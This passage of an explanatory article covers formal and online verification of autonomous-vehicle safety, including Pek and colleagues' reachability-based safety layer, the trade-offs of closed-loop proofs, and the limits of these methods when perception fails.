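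They also have not yet driven in intermediate conditions such as dusk. An even blend of a daytime and a night-time image may not resemble dusk, so a failure predicted from blended images still needs to be tested by driving in those conditions.

The emergency-braking study by Akinwande and colleagues covers the closed loop and is the closest published result to a proof for a road car. But the car is simulated and only brakes, and a learned image model replaces the camera. The controller also receives the car's exact speed, so the network only has to estimate the distance to the obstacle.

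More accurate perception made this proof harder. A network with 98,000 parameters misjudged the distance by an average of 38 centimetres, and the verifier proved 120 cells of starting states safe in about ten GPU-hours. A network with 1.73 million parameters and a different design reduced the error to 17 centimetres, but the verifier proved only 10 cells safe in the same time. The perception networks in a road car are larger still, and they must do much more than estimate the distance to one stationary obstacle.

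### Checking each manoeuvre while driving

A car can also verify its own plans on the road. Pek and colleagues place a safety layer between the software that plans the car's path and the controller that follows it. The layer checks one planned manoeuvre at a time instead of trying to prove that the planner is safe in general, so it needs no model of any neural network in the planner.

The layer first computes every position that each detected road user could legally reach over the next few seconds. It then takes the beginning of the planned path and adds an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving onto the hard shoulder. Finally, it computes the space the car could occupy along this combined path, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect control. The path is safe if, at every time t,

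O_car(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅,

which means that the two occupied areas never overlap. If the layer can't verify a new path in time, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre it verified last.

The whole online check took 16 milliseconds in a simulated highway scene and 14 in a city scene with a pedestrian crossing on red. A single piece of an F1/10 proof took more than an hour. The online check is faster because it starts from one measured situation, looks only a few seconds ahead and follows a path the planner has already chosen.

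In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) evaluated their software in simulations built from recordings of an autonomous car's drives in Munich. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the software prevented accidents without making the car drive any worse. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated an earlier form of the method on a real vehicle in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014).

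The guarantee assumes that other people obey the traffic rules. If someone breaks a rule, the software stops assuming that this person will follow it, but by then a collision may be unavoidable. Benjamin Heydecker, a transport researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, notes that the method ensures collision-free travel only "in certain specified road and traffic environments".

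Researchers have adapted the idea to other kinds of controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies it to the F1/10 car, using a model of the car's motion to compute where a steering command could take it. If a command could be unsafe, the system can switch to a safer controller. One of the controllers is a neural network trained to imitate another driver. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to propose driving actions in order of preference, and the car takes the first one that passes the reachability check.

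All these safeguards depend on correct perception. The layer designed by Pek and colleagues receives a list of detected obstacles and allows for errors in their measured position and speed, but it can't avoid a person missing from the list. A wall that goes undetected because of missing LiDAR rays would cause the same problem.

Fremont and colleagues attribute four of the Lincoln's six unsafe runs to planning, mostly because Apollo kept switching between giving way and driving on. In a fifth, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. An online check could in principle have caught these five, because it considers every legal movement of the pedestrian and rejects any plan without a safe way out. In the sixth run, the one in which the car hit the pedestrian dummy, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and during that time the check would have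 had no pedestrian to account for.
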